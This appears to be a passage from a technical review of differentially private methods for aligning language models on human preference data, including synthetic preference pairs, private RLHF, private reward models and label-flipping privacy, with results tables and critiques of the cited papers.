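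d = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)

Both texts contain the same prompt, so much of its contribution should cancel, leaving mainly the difference between the answers.

This subtraction fits the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, r(x, y) = θ · ψ(x, y), where θ is a list of weights. The difference between the two rewards is then θ · d, and the probability that the preferred answer wins is σ(θ · d). Learning what people like then means finding weights θ that point in roughly the same direction as the differences.

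With 1,024 weights, the noise would overwhelm the signal. DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so the noise's total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. In one of the experiments at ε = 4, each batch has four records, the clipping length is 1 and the noise multiplier is 0.566. The sum of the four clipped gradients has a length of at most 4, while the noise would typically have a length of 18 across 1,024 weights but only about 2.5 across 20. Gao and Yang therefore compress each difference to 20 numbers with a private version of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most.

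People also want different things from an answer, so a single set of weights may suit nobody very well. The algorithm sorts the compressed differences into five clusters, using a private version of the standard k-means method, and fits separate weights θ_k to each cluster C_k. If z_i is the compressed difference for record i, it minimises

L(θ_k) = −(1 / |C_k|) Σ log σ(θ_k · z_i)

with DP-SGD, summing over the records in the cluster. This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a linear reward model. On comparisons from Anthropic, a linear model picked the answer people preferred 66% of the time, against 62% for a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Guessing would give 50%.

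The five reward models have 100 weights in total, whereas Yu and colleagues trained millions in their generator. So few weights are relatively easy to learn under noise, but they can capture only a little of the information in the private data.

To check whether the clusters correspond to groups of people, Gao and Yang simulated two groups of annotators. GPT-4 wrote one answer to each prompt for a primary-school pupil and another for a PhD student, and each group preferred the answer written for it. Without noise, 95.6% of the preferences in one cluster came from the PhD group, and 93.1% of those in the other came from the pupil group. This was an easy case, because the two groups' differences for the same pair of answers are exact opposites. The algorithm clusters comparisons rather than people, so in real data one person's comparisons may end up in several clusters.

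### Labelling new answers

The rest of the work uses public prompts. For each one, the algorithm does the following:

1. A language model, the generator, writes five answers, with its settings adjusted to make them vary.
2. The algorithm picks one of the clusters at random, with larger clusters more likely in proportion to their size.
3. It embeds and compresses the five answers and scores them with that cluster's weights.
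4. It marks the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If their scores differ by less than 0.5, it discards the pair.

Suppose each compressed embedding had only two numbers and two of the answers were at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). A cluster with weights (2, −1) scores them 1.7 and −0.4, so it prefers the first. A cluster with weights (−1, 2) scores them −0.7 and 1.4, so it prefers the second. The synthetic dataset contains labels from both clusters, and a single model trained on it learns a compromise between their preferences.

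Public prompts save privacy budget because the algorithm does not have to learn to write like the private data. According to Ponomareva, privately fine-tuning a generator gives the best synthetic text if there is enough private data and computing power. But preference datasets are often small because human comparisons are expensive. A generator of complete pairs would also have to learn the prompt and both answers under noise. DPPrefSyn instead uses its whole privacy budget to model the preferences.

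Gao and Yang argue that it matters little if the public prompts differ from the private ones, because a person's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. That seems plausible for tone or level of detail, but less convincing for specialised uses, since a patient may want quite different things in an explanation of a diagnosis and in a packing list.

### The privacy accounting

PCA and clustering each get an eighth of the privacy budget, and the reward models get the rest. At ε = 2, the split is 0.25, 0.25 and 1.5. Each record belongs to only one cluster, so training five reward models doesn't use five times as much of the budget as training one. The privacy loss depends on the smallest cluster, where each record is most likely to appear in a batch. The algorithm therefore drops any cluster with less than a ninth of the records.

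The published privacy proof appears to have a gap. It treats PCA, clustering and DP-SGD as the only steps that use private data, but the algorithm also counts the private records in each cluster and uses these counts to choose clusters in step 2. Gao and Yang call the counts a differentially private histogram, yet neither the algorithm nor the proof adds noise to them.

The random choice of clusters probably leaks very little. In the smallest dataset, with 14,167 records, one record changes a cluster's probability by only about 1 in 14,000. The rule for dropping small clusters is a bigger problem in principle, because if a cluster is exactly at the threshold, removing one record removes its entire reward model. Adding noise to the cluster counts would largely fix both problems while barely changing the counts. Each cluster kept in this dataset has at least 1,574 records, and noise with a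 budget of ε = 0.1 would typically change that count by less than 1%.

Gao and Yang also chose a high δ of 1/n, where n is the number of private records. The convention is to stay well below 1/n, so their formal guarantee is weaker than the same ε would give with a conventional δ. Liu and colleagues used n^(−1.1), which for 14,167 records is 2.6 times smaller than 1/n. A stricter δ would require little extra noise in DP-SGD, since dividing δ by ten would take roughly a tenth more.

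### Results on three datasets

Gao and Yang treated three published datasets as private:

- OpenAssistant has 14,167 English comparisons of answers to assistant-style questions. The public prompts for it were 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, a machine-written dataset.
- Anthropic-HH has 160,800 comparisons of how helpful and harmless answers are. The public prompts were 73,900 from SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety.
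- TL;DR has 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The public prompts were BBC news articles to summarise.

The generator was a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta's LLaMA family. The researchers used the synthetic pairs to train Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO. For held-out prompts, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the ones people had preferred in the original dataset. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4o rated the two sets of answers about equally.

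| Training data | OpenAssistant | Anthropic-HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11% | 12.14% | 11.64% |
| Real pairs, ε = 2 | 6.18% | 37.02% | 62.02% |
| Real pairs, no privacy | 8.20% | 38.72% | 64.52% |
| DPPrefSyn, ε = 0.5 | 9.86% | 55.08% | 67.50% |
| DPPrefSyn, ε = 2 | 11.04% | 56.48% | 68.54% |
| DPPrefSyn, no privacy | 12.36% | 57.53% | 72.20% |

DPPrefSyn at ε = 0.5 did better than the real pairs without privacy protection. It also did better under PPO on OpenAssistant, where its win rate at ε = 4 was 10.11%, compared with 7.08% for the real pairs without privacy. When GPT-4o compared the two private models' OpenAssistant answers at ε = 2, it chose DPPrefSyn's 73% of the time.

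Private training on the real pairs could probably have done better. Gao and Yang used batches of only 16 records, while Yu and colleagues used 4,096, and larger batches reduce the effect of the noise. Gao and Yang also split the private data in half, one half for SFT and the other for DPO, to simplify the accounting. But on Anthropic-HH, private training was within two points of the same training without privacy, so reducing the noise could not have closed the gap of more than 19 points to DPPrefSyn.

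### Why synthetic pairs beat real ones

The most obvious explanation for DPPrefSyn's advantage is that it changes the answers, since adding noise to a dataset does not make it more useful. In the real datasets, "preferred" means only that a person liked one answer better than one other, and both may be poor. DPPrefSyn replaces them with the highest-scoring of five answers from a capable chat model.

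The results after SFT alone support this explanation. At this stage, the model has trained only on preferred answers, not on comparisons. On Anthropic-HH, its win rate was already 55.21% with DPPrefSyn data at ε = 2, compared with 31.98% with the real answers and no privacy. DPO then added only 1.3 points to the synthetic result. On TL;DR, the model trained on synthetic data was 39 points ahead after SFT, but DPO on the real comparisons raised the other model's win rate from 23.82% to 64.52% and reduced the gap to four points. The real comparisons were therefore very informative, even though the summaries in them were poor examples to imitate.

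Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, explain why good answers matter even in DPO. Let π_w(y | x) be the probability of finding answer y among the preferred answers to prompt x, and π_l(y | x) its probability among the rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ [ π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) ]^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

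This formula gives no support to an excellent answer that never appears among the preferred ones, so the quality of the preferred answers limits what the model can learn.

Pan and colleagues gave each prompt five answers and graded them with a public reward model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs of these answers and scored it on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. Improving the preferred answer from low quality to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the worst answer was always rejected. When the best answer was always preferred, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer was rejected. SFT on the best answers, without any rejected answers, gave 35.8. DPPrefSyn can therefore win even with quite noisy preference labels if its generator writes better answers than those in the private dataset.

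### The choice of generator

Gao and Yang also tested newer models on OpenAssistant, using Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct as generators. The private results in the table are for ε = 4.

| Trained model | Before training | Real pairs, private | Real pairs, no privacy | DPPrefSyn, Qwen generator | DPPrefSyn, Llama generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 48.17% | 54.92% | 59.41% | 86.52% | 51.69% |
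| Gemma-2-2B | 7.30% | 30.06% | 33.85% | 36.24% | 36.01% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.15% | 45.79% | 59.13% | 60.25% | 42.28% |

With the Qwen generator, DPPrefSyn beat the real pairs for all three models. With the Llama generator, it did worse than private training on the real pairs for two of the three. Changing the generator moved Qwen-3-4B's win rate by 35 points and Llama-3-8B's by 18, but made almost no difference for Gemma. Removing all the privacy noise from DPPrefSyn changed no result in this table by more than two points.

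Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, found similarly large differences without any private data. They had more than 50 open models answer users' prompts from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and then fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 250,000 conversations from one generator at a time. Its AlpacaEval score ranged from 13.44 with answers from a 104-billion-parameter model to 41.00 with answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored almost the same as the Qwen model on AlpacaEval, but fine-tuning on its answers gave a score of only 24.91, so a good chatbot does not necessarily generate good training data.

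Part of the difference seems to be style. The fine-tuned models closely copied their generator's formatting, including bold text and headings, and the judging model more often described the answers learned from Qwen as comprehensive and detailed. Feuer and Hegde also found, in a small experiment, that models learned better from generators in their own family, which may help explain why Qwen-3-4B did so well with a Qwen generator. It can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3-8B also learned more from Qwen than from Llama in Gao and Yang's experiment.

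### How much the private comparisons contributed

Gao and Yang ran two controls on OpenAssistant at ε = 4 to test whether their gains came from better prompts or a better generator. In the original comparison, again with Pythia, DPPrefSyn scored 11.85%, against 6.12% for private training on the real pairs.

In one control, they ran DPPrefSyn on the OpenAssistant prompts instead of the Alpaca ones, and its win rate fell to 10.39%. In the other, they improved the baseline's answers by using the same LLaMA generator to answer the prompts and a reward model to rank the answers, then trained Pythia privately on the resulting pairs. This raised the baseline's win rate to 9.52%. DPPrefSyn was still ahead in both cases, and they concluded that its gains did not come merely from better prompts or a stronger generator.

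But each control removes only one of the two advantages. If the improved baseline used the OpenAssistant prompts, as it probably did, the closest comparison is 10.39% against 9.52%, because the two methods then share both the prompts and the generator. The lead shrinks from 5.7 points to 0.9, or about six of the 712 test prompts. DPPrefSyn's result varied by about one point between repeated runs, so the remaining lead could be due to chance. On this dataset, most of the advantage over private training seems to come from the public prompts and the generator.

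The private comparisons may still have contributed to the results. In the main results, DPPrefSyn at ε = 0.5 differs from DPPrefSyn without privacy only in the amount of noise in what the algorithm learned from these comparisons. Removing the noise raised the win rate by 2.5 points on OpenAssistant, 2.4 on Anthropic-HH and 4.7 on TL;DR. The full contribution may be larger, since the algorithm still learns something at ε = 0.5. By comparison, the total improvement over the untrained model on Anthropic-HH was 45 points.

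A better control would use the same generator and public prompts but take the labels from a public reward model or choose them at random. Gao and Yang didn't run this control. Their baseline for ε = 0 is the model before any training, so it hasn't been trained on the generator's answers or the private preferences.

The published examples of synthetic pairs also raise doubts about what the labels measure. In all five OpenAssistant examples, the preferred answer is the longer one. One preferred answer explains why 4/16 equals 1/4 by saying that the numerator, 4, equals 1/4. In a TL;DR example, the source is a short notice about a tropical storm and how forecasters set storm categories. The preferred summary adds a wind speed and other details that are not in the notice, while the rejected one stays closer to the text. These are too few examples to establish a pattern, but a linear score on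 20 numbers may well capture length and style better than accuracy.

### Public models and chat logs as an alternative

If most of the benefit comes from a good generator, a company could skip the private data and have that generator answer public prompts. Feuer and Hegde had the Qwen model answer about 247,000 WildChat conversations and combined the results with some public mathematics and general-knowledge data. A Llama model trained on this mixture scored higher on average across nine benchmarks than one trained on Tulu 3, a carefully assembled public dataset more than twice the size.

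However, public chat logs are an imperfect substitute for a company's own. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots for creative writing, describes WildChat as probably the best public dataset of its kind but not representative of ChatGPT users. WildChat's volunteers found the chatbot on a website for machine-learning developers, and heavy users account for an unusually large share of the conversations. As with Chatbot Arena, researchers also found sensitive details in WildChat that its creators' automatic filters had missed.

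Private data should matter more when it contains something that public models do not know. Liu and colleagues designed their test about invented creatures to measure this. They required the generator and the trained model to start from the same base model, because otherwise the trained model might improve simply by learning from a stronger generator. None of the seven earlier studies of private synthetic text that they reviewed had done this.

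One of the methods they tested, Private Evolution, uses private data only to select among texts that a public model writes, as DPPrefSyn does. After training on Private Evolution's output at ε = 10, a one-billion-parameter model answered 0.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 1.0% before training. The generator had not been trained on the facts, so there were no correct texts to select. DPPrefSyn has the same limitation, even though it tries to transfer preferences rather than knowledge. If a hospital's doctors prefer answers that follow a protocol no public model was trained on, none of the five candidates is likely to follow it.

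The value of private comparisons therefore depends on who is training the model. A company with a weak model can gain a great deal from a strong public generator, even without private preferences. A leading developer has no stronger model to copy, so its own model has to write the candidates, and any improvement depends on choosing well among them. For that developer, the few points DPPrefSyn gained when the noise was removed are a better indication of what private comparisons can add than its 18-point lead over real data on Anthropic-HH.

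## Training privately on the real data

A company can also train on its users' real prompts, answers and judgements, using DP-SGD to make the training private. It then needs no generator, and the model learns from what people actually asked and preferred. For example, a hospital could train on its doctors' own replies, which the method of Yu and colleagues would leave out. The guarantee covers the finished model, but each new model trained on the same records uses more of the privacy budget.

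In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) developed what they believe to be the first private version of RLHF. Their motivating example is an app that turns users' prompts into designs and collects feedback on them, where no employee may look at the prompts or the feedback. Users judge the designs themselves, so no annotator has to read anything.

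### Privacy in every stage of RLHF

Wu and colleagues divide the private data into three parts that share no records, one for each stage:

1. DP-SGD fine-tunes the language model on prompts with reference answers.
2. A copy of a fine-tuned model gets an extra layer that outputs a single number, and DP-SGD trains it on preference pairs to become the reward model.
3. A private version of PPO trains the language model against that reward model on a third set of prompts.

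If each stage has a budget of ε, the whole process also has a budget of ε, not 3ε, because each record enters only one stage and later stages depend on it only through an output that is already private. This rule, called parallel composition, assumes that each person contributes to only one of the three parts. For someone with one record in each, the guarantee weakens to 3ε. A company whose users contribute to every stage would have to split the budget between stages, which the framework allows but the experiments did not cover.

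Adding noise only in the last stage is not enough to protect the preference pairs, even though the company releases only the final language model. That noise is only large enough to hide one prompt. A preference pair affects the reward model, which scores every answer, so one pair can shift every gradient in every batch. The accounting for DP-SGD also relies on each record being absent from most batches, and this fails if a pair can affect every batch through the reward model. Wu and colleagues therefore make the reward model private before the last stage begins. They leave open whether another method could avoid this step.

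PPO also has to change. It normally draws a batch of prompts, generates and scores the answers, and then goes over the same batch several times, four by default in the software Wu and colleagues used. The standard privacy accounting assumes a fresh random batch instead. Wu and colleagues therefore go over each batch only once. They also enlarge the batch from 256 prompts to 4,096 and update the model after every 256 prompts instead of every 16. Using a single pass did not measurably lower the reward in a test at ε = 4, where the average was 2.74 with one pass, 2.73 with four and 2.64 with eight.

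### Results on film reviews and summaries

In the easier of two experiments, GPT-2 models learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A public sentiment classifier provided the reward, so the experiment didn't require training a reward model. At ε = 4, the largest model scored 3.20, compared with 3.45 for the best model trained without privacy and about −0.3 before training. But positive sentiment is an easy goal. The private model continued the opening "I loathe, despise," with "love this movie! I was really happy!"

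Summarising Reddit posts required all three stages, which used 100,000 posts for fine-tuning, 179,000 human comparisons and 200,000 prompts for PPO. The table shows how much PPO changed each model's average reward from its level after fine-tuning.

| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.22 | +0.05 | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.09 | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.21 | +1.06 |
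| GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | +0.63 | +0.54 | +0.42 | +0.95 |

At ε = 1, PPO made all three models worse. At ε = 4, it improved them by between a fifth and a little over half as much as it did without privacy. Privacy hurt fine-tuning much less. GPT-2 Large scored 0.52 after private fine-tuning at ε = 4 and 0.54 after ordinary fine-tuning.

The comparison probably overstates how much privacy hurts performance. Wu and colleagues scored every model with the non-private reward model because they expected it to be more accurate. But the non-private language models had been trained to score well on that reward model, including where it was wrong, while the private ones had been trained with a different one. They also had only enough computing power to run PPO for one pass over the prompts, compared with 100 in the private film review runs, and they say the shorter training hurts private models. The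 models are also very small by current standards, and larger ones usually did better in these experiments.

### Noise only in the reward model

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes adding noise only when training the reward model. The reward model is trained privately on all the preference pairs, and everything else is derived from it by post-processing, so no other stage needs a share of the data or the privacy budget.

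They choose the reward model because its gradients are easier to control. The gradients in PPO and DPO contain the term

∇ log π_θ(y | x) = ∇π_θ(y | x) / π_θ(y | x)

If the model gives an answer a probability close to zero, this term can be extremely large. DP-SGD then has to clip many gradients heavily, which limits each record's influence but also distorts the direction of training.

A simple reward model avoids the problem. Cho and Sun use a linear one, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), as DPPrefSyn does, and train only its weights θ. A frozen language model supplies φ(x, y), a d-dimensional vector of length at most L. The gradient for one comparison is the difference between the two answers' vectors, multiplied by a number between -1 and 1, so its length is at most 2L. If the clipping threshold is 2L, clipping never changes a gradient, and only the added noise distorts the training.

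Cho and Sun use the reward model to choose answers directly. The ideal choice follows the distribution

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( η r̃(x, y) )

where π₀ is the reference model, r̃ is the private reward and η sets how far the result may move away from the reference model (it is the inverse of β in RLHF). A chatbot has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute this, so the system approximates it with best-of-N sampling: the reference model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest private reward. This makes every request about N times as expensive to answer. The guarantee also covers only the preference data. If the company had fine-tuned the reference model on private records without protection, those records could still leak.

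### How much reward privacy costs in theory

Cho and Sun prove a limit on the reward lost by this method, under four assumptions:

- The prompts are independent draws from one distribution, the reference model writes both answers, and people choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- The true reward is a linear function of φ.
- The differences between the two answers' lists vary in all d directions. The variation in the weakest direction is λ, which must be above zero.
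- No policy under consideration makes any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference model does.

The loss Δ is the gap between the best possible policy and the private one, measured as average true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With n comparisons, and with high probability,

Δ ≤ Õ( ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²) )

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The term ηd/n is the cost of learning from limited data, and ηd/(n²ε²) is the additional cost of privacy. Doubling the data halves the cost of learning but cuts the cost of privacy to a quarter.

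They also prove that no private algorithm can do much better. For ε up to 1 and a fixed η, every such algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least

c · max{ d/n, min( 1/(nε), d/(n²ε²) ) }

for some constant c, again ignoring logarithms. The proof constructs two situations that differ only on a rare kind of prompt. A good algorithm has to behave differently in each, but privacy limits how strongly it can react to the few records that tell them apart. The upper and lower bounds agree when n is above 1/ε², where the privacy term is the smaller one. They also agree between d/ε and 1/ε², where privacy dominates, though this range exists only if d is below 1/ε. With fewer comparisons than either condition requires, the best possible rate remains unknown.

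The constants missing from this result evidently matter. Read literally, it means that privacy at ε = 1 adds almost nothing to the loss on any realistic dataset. But in Cho and Sun's own simulations, with 1,000 comparisons and at most nine weights, relaxing ε from 1 to 2 cut the loss from about 0.043 to 0.020, which could not happen if the privacy term were negligible.

One of these constants, λ, makes the theorem hard to apply to a real language model. The theorem requires at least (32L²/λ) · log(d/ρ) comparisons, where ρ is the probability that the bound fails. Two lists of Euclidean length L can differ by at most 2L, and the square of this difference is spread over d directions, so λ can be at most 4L²/d. The theorem therefore requires at least 8d · log(d/ρ) comparisons. For lists of 2,048 numbers and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 174,000 comparisons, more than the 160,800 in Anthropic-HH.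 The bound describes how the loss shrinks with more data, but it can't be used to predict the size of the loss for a chatbot.

Cho and Sun also compared their method with private versions of DPO and two-stage RLHF in simulations at ε = 1 with 1,000 comparisons. With a strong penalty for leaving the reference model (η = 0.5), the loss was 0.024 for their method, 0.059 for RLHF and 0.270 for DPO. The DPO loss was almost five times the largest possible improvement on the reference model, so private DPO made the policy much worse than no training. With a weaker penalty (η = 1), DPO and their method were about equal. At η = 2 and with only 100 comparisons, DPO did better, because a high η amplifies errors in the reward model. On Anthropic-HH, with Google's small Gemma-2B model, Cho and Sun report better results than the private baselines at every budget they tried.

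### Adding noise when the model answers

In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) add noise later still, each time a reward model selects an answer, to protect the model's training data even if the model was not trained privately. They want to stop an attacker from sending carefully chosen prompts to a best-of-N service and inferring from its selections whether a certain preference pair was in the training data.

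Their simpler algorithm, PrivBoN, adds a random number to each candidate's score and returns the answer with the highest noisy score. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale

σ = 2Δ_r / ε

where Δ_r is the most that one person's data can change any score. The probability of selecting an answer is then proportional to exp(score/σ). If Δ_r is 0.1 and ε is 0.8, σ is 0.25, and an answer that scores half a point more than its only rival wins 88% of the time.

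This randomness can improve the answers. Ordinary best-of-N picks worse answers once N becomes too large, because the top score increasingly goes to an answer that the reward model has overrated. Some randomness reduces the problem, and Jain and colleagues calculate when privacy requires no more of it than good selection does. This is the case when ε is at least

ε* = 2Δ_r √C / ε_RM

Here ε_RM is the reward model's typical error, and C measures how far the ideal policy departs from what the language model would write anyway. With Δ_r = 0.1, C = 2 and an error of 0.35, privacy is "free" for any ε above about 0.8. A more accurate reward model raises this threshold because there is less reason to ignore the scores. With an error of 0.07, ε must be at least 4.

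Every answer uses up some of the privacy budget, which is the main obstacle to using this in practice. A hundred answers at ε = 0.8 each add up to ε = 80 if the losses are simply added, whereas a privately trained reward model can score any number of answers without further privacy loss. A second algorithm, PrivITP, reduces the problem by accepting or rejecting candidates one at a time. Its privacy loss depends on when it stops, so stopping early saves budget for later requests, though a popular chatbot would still use up a small budget quickly.

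The noise also depends on Δ_r, which is very hard to determine for a neural network trained in the ordinary way. The safe choice is the full range of the scores. If the scores run from 0 to 5, σ at ε = 0.8 would be 12.5, and the selection would be almost random.

### Conflicting results for private DPO

To protect whole preference pairs in DPO, a company has to add noise to the training of the language model itself. Two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether this works.

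Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using DPO with three private optimisers: DP-Adam, which Yu and colleagues also used; DP-AdamW, a close variant; and DP-SGD in the narrow sense, which applies the noisy gradients directly. A separate, public reward model scored the trained models' answers to 300 prompts.

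| Optimiser | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-AdamW | 1.598 | 1.493 | 1.702 | 1.881 | 1.874 | 1.873 |
| DP-Adam | 1.563 | 1.461 | 1.672 | 1.853 | 1.839 | 1.843 |
| DP-SGD | 1.525 | 1.498 | 1.589 | 1.686 | 1.602 | 1.647 |

At ε = 3, DP-AdamW matched training without privacy. At ε = 1, every optimiser scored below its own result for ε = 0. It is unclear whether the models at ε = 1 were worse than before training, because ε = 0 may not represent the starting model, as it normally would. Chen and colleagues describe it as training on purely random updates, and its scores differ between optimisers, whereas the starting model should get about the same score regardless of optimiser.

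Jiang and colleagues found that models learned almost nothing from private DPO, even with a much looser budget of ε = 16. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Anthropic-HH and measured how often it raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. It did so for 55% of held-out pairs, compared with 64% after ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing. Private training lowered the DPO loss only from 0.693 to 0.688, while ordinary training lowered it to 0.62. They report similar results for a Llama and a Pythia model of about the same size.

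There are reasons to doubt the more favourable result. Chen and colleagues describe a conservative way of calculating ε that adds up the privacy loss over passes through the data, but elsewhere they say they used the moments accountant, a tighter method that they had said was not directly applicable to their sampling. Their algorithm also clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient, then adds noise without dividing it by the batch size. If the program did this, the noise would be far larger than the gradient, so the actual program was probably different. The published scores for a third model, DeepSeek-7B, are also odd. DPO beats PPO by exactly 0.0250 at all eight budgets, with both DP-Adam and DP-SGD, but separate training runs with random noise would be unlikely to differ by a constant.

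### Possible causes

The negative result has a different weakness. Jiang and colleagues used settings poorly suited to private training, keeping those of the original, non-private DPO paper and changing only the clipping threshold.

| Setting | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 64 | 256 |
| Trained parameters | Apparently all 3 billion | Not stated |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
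| Passes over the data | 1 | 3 |
| Measure | Probabilities of existing answers | Scores of newly written answers |

Batch size and the number of trained parameters together determine how large the noise is relative to the signal. Jiang and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 0.37 and clipped each gradient to a length of at most 1. The 64 clipped gradients in a batch could add up to a length of at most 64, while the noise across 3 billion parameters had a length of about 20,000, more than 300 times as much. Yu and colleagues trained 13.1 million LoRA parameters in batches of 4,096, where the gradients could add up to a length of 4,096 and the noise had a length of about 2,900. Total length overstates the harm, since much of the noise falls in directions that barely affect the model's answers, but the ratio of noise to maximum signal was more than 400 times higher in Jiang and colleagues'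 setup.

The learning rate may also have been too low. The loss hardly moved, which suggests that the model stayed near its starting point rather than being damaged by noise. Adam-type optimisers divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, so when noise makes up most of the gradient, the useful part of each step is tiny. Jiang and colleagues tried clipping thresholds from 0.1 to 100 without clear improvement, but this may not have helped diagnose the problem, because as long as most gradients exceed the threshold, changing it scales the signal and the noise equally and the optimiser cancels the change. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, searched for a separate learning rate for private training.

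Using each pair only once may have made the results worse. More passes require more noise per step for the same ε, but they also give the model more chances to learn. Wu and colleagues followed earlier work on private fine-tuning by combining large batches with long training, and they trained their private reward model for 50 passes over the comparisons.

The choice of measure could also explain part of the disagreement. In Gao and Yang's experiments on the same dataset, private training came close to ordinary training on win rate, despite even smaller batches. But their training included fine-tuning on preferred answers, which by itself can improve the answers a model writes, even if the model learns little about which of two existing answers people prefer.

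The two papers used different batch sizes, learning rates, numbers of passes and measures. It is unclear from the papers whether the number of trained parameters also differed. Neither paper varied any of these settings separately, so none is a confirmed cause. Based on the arithmetic, small batches and full-model training are the most likely reasons for the failure at ε = 16, followed closely by the low learning rate. Repeating that experiment with LoRA, batches of several thousand pairs and a learning rate chosen for private training would test this.

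### Memory and time

Clipping also slows training and increases memory use, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every record, whereas ordinary training needs only the batch average. Jiang and colleagues report that private DPO took six times as long as ordinary DPO on their 3-billion-parameter model. Large models normally train with their parameters and gradients divided among many processors, but they say this is incompatible with clipping each record's gradient. Every processor then has to hold the whole model, its gradients and the optimiser's data. This took more than 80 GB per processor for the 3-billion-parameter model, and larger models did not fit in the 96 GB available on each processor.

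Storing each record's gradient takes much less memory when only a small part of the model is trained. One record's gradient takes up about 12 GB for 3 billion parameters in single precision, but only about 52 MB for the LoRA parameters that Yu and colleagues trained, and about 8 kB for a linear reward model with 2,048 weights.

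## Protecting only the annotator's preference

For each preference pair, DP-SGD hides the prompt, both answers and the choice between them. Jiang and colleagues argue that when the prompt and answers are public or machine-written, much of the noise it adds protects nothing and only makes the model worse. They propose a guarantee that covers only the choice. The choice is a single bit, so a method can hide it without altering the rest of the record.

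### Public text, private judgements

OpenAI's dataset of Reddit summaries fits this description, and *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives two more examples from expert work. Doctors might compare diagnoses that a model wrote from published case reports, and policymakers might compare model-written analyses of public proposals. Anyone may read the text, but the comparisons reveal how a doctor makes decisions or what a policymaker thinks of a proposal.

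Formally, preference privacy requires a private method M to satisfy the following for every prompt x with answers y_w and y_l, and every set O of possible outputs:

Pr[ M(x, y_w, y_l) ∈ O ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(x, y_l, y_w) ∈ O ]

The attacker knows the text and can inspect the finished model and any version saved during training. Only the annotator's ranking of the answers is secret. The definition has no δ, because hiding one bit doesn't require the Gaussian noise used in DP-SGD.

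### The bias from flipped labels

The simplest way to meet this definition is to apply randomised response to every preference and run ordinary DPO on the result. Randomised response reverses each preference with probability q = 1 / (1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1 and 38% at ε = 0.5.

Suppose that 90% of people would prefer the first of two answers. After flipping at ε = 1, only 68% of the recorded preferences favour it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference means a reward difference of 2.20, while a 68% preference means a difference of only 0.78. DPO learns the smaller difference because it fits the recorded preferences. The model still favours the first answer, because flipping doesn't change which answer has the majority, but much less strongly than people do. More data doesn't correct this systematic error.

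### Correcting for the flips

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, removed this bias for linear reward models by changing the loss. They proved that the error in d weights learned from n flipped comparisons is at most about

(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1) · √(d/n)

leaving out constants, compared with √(d/n) without privacy. No method that randomises each label before the learner sees it can do much better. The extra factor is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 1.1 at ε = 3. Since the error falls with the square root of n, compensating for the flips takes about 4.7 times as many comparisons at ε = 1 and 17 times as many at ε = 0.5.

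A developer trusted with the true labels can do better by adding noise once, to the training objective, instead of to every label. The extra error from privacy then shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. In simulations with up to 10,000 artificial comparisons, this gave a lower error than flipping labels at the same ε. But the guarantee relies on the simple shape of a linear model's loss, so it does not directly apply to DPO on a language model.

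The corrected loss does carry over. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, developed a version for DPO, though they were concerned with annotators' mistakes rather than privacy. Let L(a, b) be the DPO loss for a pair in which a beat b. If the dataset records that a beat b, and the chance that the record is wrong is q, their loss is

[ (1 − q) · L(a, b) − q · L(b, a) ] / (1 − 2q)

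At ε = 1, this is 1.58 times the loss for the recorded order minus 0.58 times the loss for the reverse order. Its average over the random flips equals the DPO loss on the true preference.

The researchers tested it by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them flipped, which corresponds to ε = 0.41. Ordinary DPO on the flipped pairs reached an average reward of 0.88 out of 1. The corrected loss reached 0.99, the same as DPO on the original pairs. This was a favourable case, since a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner.

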